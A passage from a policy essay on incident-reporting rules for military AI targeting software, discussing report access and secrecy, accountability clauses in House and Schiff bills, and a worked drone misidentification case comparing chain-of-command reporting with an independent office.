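Version numbers will matter more if the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for new models, because reports from consecutive months may concern different models. Section 1512 would also require a registry of each system's version history. If the incident form filled in the version automatically from that registry, officers would not have to look it up, and analysts could see which reports concern the same version.

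A first report will often be wrong or incomplete, because the reporting officer may not yet know who was in the building that was hit. The form should stay open so that somebody can add a damage assessment or a relative's account weeks later. Someone also has to be responsible for returning to it, or the database will fill up with uncorrected first reports.

### Who may read the reports

A file of everything that a country's targeting software gets wrong would be valuable to an enemy. If the file showed that a model fails to detect trucks under a certain kind of netting, the enemy would use that netting to hide its trucks. A central database increases the danger because a single theft would expose every unit's discoveries. Opponents of wide sharing are right about this, and a leak could get soldiers killed.

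Keeping the reports within a small office also has a drawback, because a pilot or targeting officer can't avoid a fault they haven't heard of. One compromise is to give users instructions without the explanation, since most need to know when to stop trusting the software and what to do then, but not why it fails. In 1991, an instruction to restart Patriot every eight hours would have protected the batteries without revealing the error in the system's clock.

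This doesn't always work, because a warning not to trust the software about trucks under netting reveals the fault. The headquarters could broaden the warning to all covered vehicles, which would hide what triggers the fault but make officers spend time checking many vehicles that the software identifies correctly. Secrecy usually matters less when a fault endangers civilians, because an enemy has less to gain from knowing that a drone mistakes farmers for soldiers, though it might use the knowledge to provoke a scandal or waste the drones.

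Sharing reports with allies is another difficulty. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so a fault in software that NATO and the US military both use could affect allied officers who have no right to read American reports. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and a warning sent only to US units would not have helped the Tornado's crew. None of the three bills' reporting provisions requires the Pentagon to warn allies.

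Reporting to Congress serves a different purpose, since lawmakers can't fix a model but can ask why nobody else has. The House draft calls for an unclassified annual report giving the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrections. This would let outsiders see whether the programme was receiving any reports at all. However, a rise from 40 incidents to 400 might only mean that officers had started to trust the reporting system. If the Pentagon expects headlines saying the software has become ten times worse, it has a reason to discourage reports. Publishing separate counts of near misses and harmful strikes would make that misreading less likely.

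### Who has to answer

Under the House draft, the official sorts every report by whether it needs a response locally, from the programme that runs the software, or from the whole department. For reports in the last category, the official must demand a written correction plan and check that its measures are in place "before continued operational use".

This is the strongest clause in the draft, and its strength may discourage officials from using it. If an official classified a Maven fault as department-wide during a war, Maven might have to stop until somebody had checked the correction. The official could avoid this by classifying the fault as a matter for the programme, a category that doesn't require a plan. But the clause requires only the measures in the plan, and these could begin with a restriction or an extra check. If the Pentagon made clear that such temporary measures count, the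 official would have less reason to choose a lower category.

People who fear delay have a serious argument, because at 1,000 targets a day, a two-day suspension holds up 2,000 strikes. If a fault has raised the error rate from 1 to 3 percent, the suspension also prevents about 40 mistaken strikes that the fault would have added (2,000 × 0.02). Whether the delay is justified depends on the targets. A missile launcher may fire before the suspension ends, while a warehouse will still be there afterwards. The official might therefore suspend the software for fixed targets and let officers keep using it for launchers, with a second person checking.

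The draft sets no deadline for the official to sort a report or for anyone to finish a plan, and it doesn't require a reply to the person who filed the report. An officer who hears nothing will probably assume nobody read the report, and may not write another. A two-line reply within a few days would be enough, even if it only said that the office had one similar report and was looking for more.

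Schiff's bill is stricter about systems already in use. After a review, the Pentagon would have to stop using any system it couldn't certify as meeting the bill's main requirements, and send Congress a plan to repair or retire it. This would put pressure on the department, but it might also tempt officials to certify a doubtful system to avoid losing it immediately.

### One drone report under two designs

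Kwik's Drone case illustrates the effect of these choices. In it, an army's drones mistake civilians in patterned clothing for fighters. Suppose eight platoons each have one such incident, on days 2, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 29 of the operation. The table tracks the second platoon's report.

In the first design, commanders must report civilian deaths to the next level up, only the chain of command reads the reports, and nobody has a deadline. In the second, each unit has a responsible-AI officer who sends reports both to the commander and to an independent office. Reporting near misses is voluntary. The office must respond within two days and can impose temporary restrictions.

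| Day | Reports go only through the chain of command | Reports also go to an independent office |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The platoon commander reports a civilian death | The responsible-AI officer adds the drone's software version and its recording |
| 6 | The company commander asks whether the operator set up the drone properly | The office finds the report from day 2 and asks every platoon about mistakes involving civilians |
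| 8 | The battalion opens an investigation into this strike | Another platoon replies that its drone dived at a shepherd and missed; the office bars the drones from areas with local civilians |
| 20 | The investigator finds that the drone had passed its tests, and calls the death an accident | Engineers compare the recordings and begin to suspect the clothing |
| 30 | A monthly summary lists eight weapon malfunctions | The restriction is still in force while engineers test a repair |

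Under the first design, everyone does a reasonable job on one strike, but the drones are still flying on day 30. The second design would prevent the last six incidents if every platoon obeyed the restriction.

The second design depends on people sending reports. If platoons reported only 30 percent of the incidents, and nobody mentioned the shepherd, the office would have about a one in four chance of receiving fewer than two reports all month (0.7^8 + 8 × 0.3 × 0.7^7 ≈ 0.26), which would leave it knowing no more than a single platoon.

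The chain of command could also do much better without a new office. A battalion commander who read both reports on day 6 could ground the drones that afternoon, probably faster than the office could. The first design fails because no one is assigned to compare reports, and the army could assign a battalion staff officer to do it. An independent office is more useful when the platoons belong to different battalions, or when the commander doesn't want to lose the drones.

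The restriction might also be a mistake, because the two deaths and one near miss that the office has on day 8 could be a coincidence. Platoons in populated areas would spend at least three weeks without a weapon that had been protecting them, and some soldiers might die as a result. The office could limit this risk by setting a date, say day 15, by which it must either show evidence for keeping the restriction or lift it.
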